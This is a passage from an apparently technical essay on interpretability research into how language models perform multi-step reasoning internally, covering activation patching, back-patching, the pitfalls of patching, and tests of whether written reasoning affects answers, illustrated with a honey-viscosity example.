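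Disturbing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", the intermediate concept, as one would expect if "capital" normally acts on "Texas". Disturbing the "Dallas Texas" group left "Austin" as the most likely answer, at 53%, but most of the remaining probability went to other capitals, counting "Oklahoma" as one because it is probably the start of "Oklahoma City". Disturbing the group for western capitals had almost no effect despite its relevant label, so a label in such a map is weak evidence that the model depends on the concept.

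The intermediate step seems to be common in questions about capitals. The automated method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found features for the right state or country in 97 of 100 questions, and people found them in two of the other three. These results show that the features contribute to the computation, but not how much the answer depends on them. Capitals may also be an unusually easy case, since Anthropic's concept swaps worked better for countries than for number words.

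### Shortcuts around the middle step

A model can answer a two-hop question without the middle step if its training text links the two ends. Yoko Ono's name often appears near "Imagine", so a model could go straight from the song to her. To filter out such questions, Biran and colleagues tested each model on "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and dropped the question if the model still produced the right answer. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. Shortcut questions could make up a much higher share of those answered correctly, since a model that can use a shortcut is more likely to be right.

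The same filter would be useful for the jar question. If a model outputs "honey" when the prompt mentions the two jars but leaves out what happens to them, it may be biased towards that word. The filter would miss an association that depends on the whole question, such as one between "honey", "empties" and "last".

Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts more thoroughly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. It is unclear why a real fact helps, and newer models may do better.

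A question about velm requires the model to combine invented behaviour with the real rule that thick liquids pour slowly, which is the easier combination. The description of velm is also in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it from training. A failure on velm would therefore be stronger evidence than these results are against the view that the model works out viscosity.

### Second steps that begin too late

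Models often fail on two-hop questions, such as "Who is the wife of the performer of 'Imagine'?", even when they can recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that too few layers remain for the second step. Early layers identify the performer as John Lennon, but if that result reaches the last token too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

They tested this by back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue, which gave it another chance to use the early layers. Among questions that the models had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts, at least one back-patch produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases. In a similar example from Hussein and colleagues, a model was asked for the largest city in sushi's country of origin. It could get from sushi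 to Japan and from Japan to Tokyo, but it failed on the combined question until they moved a hidden state back to an earlier word.

Those success rates are upper limits, because a case counted as a success if any one edit worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer to try at each position, so some edits might produce the right name by chance. A good control would count how often the same search produces a particular wrong name of the same type. The timing evidence is also mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate concept became decodable later in failed cases than in successful ones, but in the other two it became decodable slightly earlier.

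*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests another explanation, which is that the output of the first step may not be in a form the second step can use. The researchers replaced the state of a middle entity at layer 5 with the state of the same entity from a different context. If the model represents the entity the same way in both contexts, the answer should stay the same. The swap increasingly preserved the answer as training progressed, and the researchers attribute the model's growing ability to answer new two-hop questions to the alignment of these states. For viscosity, the corresponding test would take the state for "thick" from a sentence about motor oil and insert it into the question about honey. A model might represent both liquids as thick but in different forms, only one of which leads to "slow".

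### Longer chains can reverse the order

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. In two-step questions, the intermediate concept was decodable at an earlier layer than the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. In Llama 3, the concept first became decodable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. In four-step questions, the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate concept was not decodable at the subject of the question until layer 5.6.

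Readouts from such early layers are noisy, and lucky guesses can skew the average first layer at which an answer appears. The reversal in Llama 3's four-step questions remained after the researchers filtered out unreliable readouts in several ways. They suggest that models recall many related facts at once in the early layers, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. An early answer could then come from this recall rather than from completing a chain of steps. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens damaged the answer more than corrupting them at the subject. In the stronger Llama 3, corrupting them at the subject did much more damage. So the early answer had less influence in the stronger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

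In the test that combines two laws, warming honey lowers its viscosity, which makes a bead sink faster. If speed became readable from the model's activations before viscosity did, that would be only weak evidence against the view that the model computes viscosity first, because the early reading could be an initial estimate that the model later replaces. Researchers would have to patch the viscosity representation and see whether the predicted speed changes.

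### Objections to patching

Critics of patching mainly worry that an edit may put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, that other components may compensate for it, or that it may work through a route unrelated to the property.

A model's response to a state it would never produce may reveal little about its normal behaviour. This is a particular concern when researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its word vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds tentative evidence that some corruptions push models outside their usual range, and that the choice of method and metric can change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching between two ordinary prompts. Even then, a natural honey state may clash with the surrounding water states. Researchers can check for this by replacing the state at "honey"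 with one from another sentence about honey. If that also changes the answer, patching itself causes the damage.

For edits along a single direction, researchers can keep the reading within the range that real liquids produce and compare the effect with random edits of the same size. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes stricter controls in its design for the Dallas question. It tests 49 other states against several sets of features, including 22 features that people selected, the most influential features regardless of label, and a set with shuffled labels. A similar experiment on viscosity would show whether features labelled "thick" do more than equally influential features with other labels.

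Some attention heads act as backups. They have little effect until researchers disable another head, and then they replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 4 to D would lower D by only 1.2, making the head look less important than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by holding later components at their original values or by removing the property at several layers at once. Anthropic's team did something similar when it stopped later layers from restoring a concept.

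Editing a hidden state along a direction that tracks viscosity may change the answer for a reason unrelated to viscosity. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 5 for honey and 0 for water, but later layers don't use it. The second entry is 0 for every liquid, and later layers set D to −3 plus 2.5 times that entry. The direction (0.6, 0.8) ranks the two liquids correctly, with readings of 3 for honey and 0 for water. To give water honey's reading, a researcher adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to its state. D rises from −3 to 3, which recovers 75% of the difference in the original example, but the whole effect comes from the second entry, which does not vary with viscosity.

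Replacing the entire state shows the mistake. Honey's state is (5, 0), so D stays at −3 and the patch recovers nothing. The model in this example must get its normal answer about honey from another position. There is therefore reason to doubt a direction if patching it works but patching the full state doesn't. Path patching, which lets an edit reach only one chosen later component, can show which route the effect takes. It can also distinguish a component that passes information on from one that only strengthens or weakens a signal already on its way to the answer.

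The draft checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) covers several of these points. Auditors should measure both prompts before patching, confirm that the corruption produces ordinary inputs, and repeat the test with other prompts and metrics. They should also look for redundant components and for negative components, which work against the right answer.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

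In all of these experiments, the model answers immediately. A chatbot may instead write "Honey is more viscous than water, so it flows more slowly" before it answers. Lincroft and colleagues explain that the model generates one token at a time, appends it to the text and runs again. The word "viscous" is then part of the input, and every later token can attend to it from the first layer.

Writing out the result of the first step is similar to back-patching, because that result re-enters at the first layer and the second step can use every layer. Yang and colleagues note that models can answer the question about Stevie Wonder's mother when the prompt states both facts. Models trained on invented facts can also answer two-hop questions accurately if they write out the middle step. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching if the only goal is correct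 answers.

Naming the property in the text makes internal reasoning harder to study. Once "viscous" appears, a probe can detect it as a surface feature, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have represented viscosity on its own. The model could also produce a correct explanation through a chain of word associations.

The explanation may also play no part in the answer. The model might choose "honey" before writing anything and then produce a plausible reason. Researchers can test this by interrupting the explanation at different points and asking for an immediate answer. If the answer is the same before and after "viscous" appears, the model didn't need the word, although it may still have used it.

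Changing the written text is a more direct test. After a model reads about the two beads and writes "dosk is the more viscous liquid", a researcher could replace "dosk" with "velm" and let it finish. If the answer matched the edited sentence, that would show that the model used the text it had written. An answer that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because the model may have drawn on the description of the beads, which contradicts the edited sentence. Blocking attention from the answer to that description would help, since the edited sentence would then be the main remaining source. This would be less effective with real honey, because the model could still recall from training that honey is thick.

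### What each view predicts

The views about intermediate steps and state changes are compatible, since a model could compute viscosity in a form that researchers can see clearly only by comparing two prompts. In the table, "removed" means that researchers have also blocked any backups they know of.

| Test | The property is an intermediate step | The model only links words and numbers | Knowledge shows in state changes |
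|---|---|---|---|
| Read viscosity from the hidden states | It appears before the answer and distinguishes cold honey from warm | "Thick" may appear, but a readout does no better than word counts | A single state may look uninformative, while the difference between cold and warm honey has the right sign |
| Swap the viscosities of honey and water | The answers to "which empties first?" and "which empties last?" both reverse | The answers don't both reverse, though one word may become more likely in both | Reversing the state change reverses the predicted effect of warming |
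| Remove viscosity | Comparisons fail unless a memorised link supplies the answer | Answers about familiar liquids survive | The model no longer distinguishes cold honey from warm, but may still rank honey above water |
| Describe an invented liquid | The reading and the answer both follow Stokes's law | The answer follows words such as "slow" and "hour" | The reading rises when the bead takes longer, and stays level when a lighter bead explains the delay |
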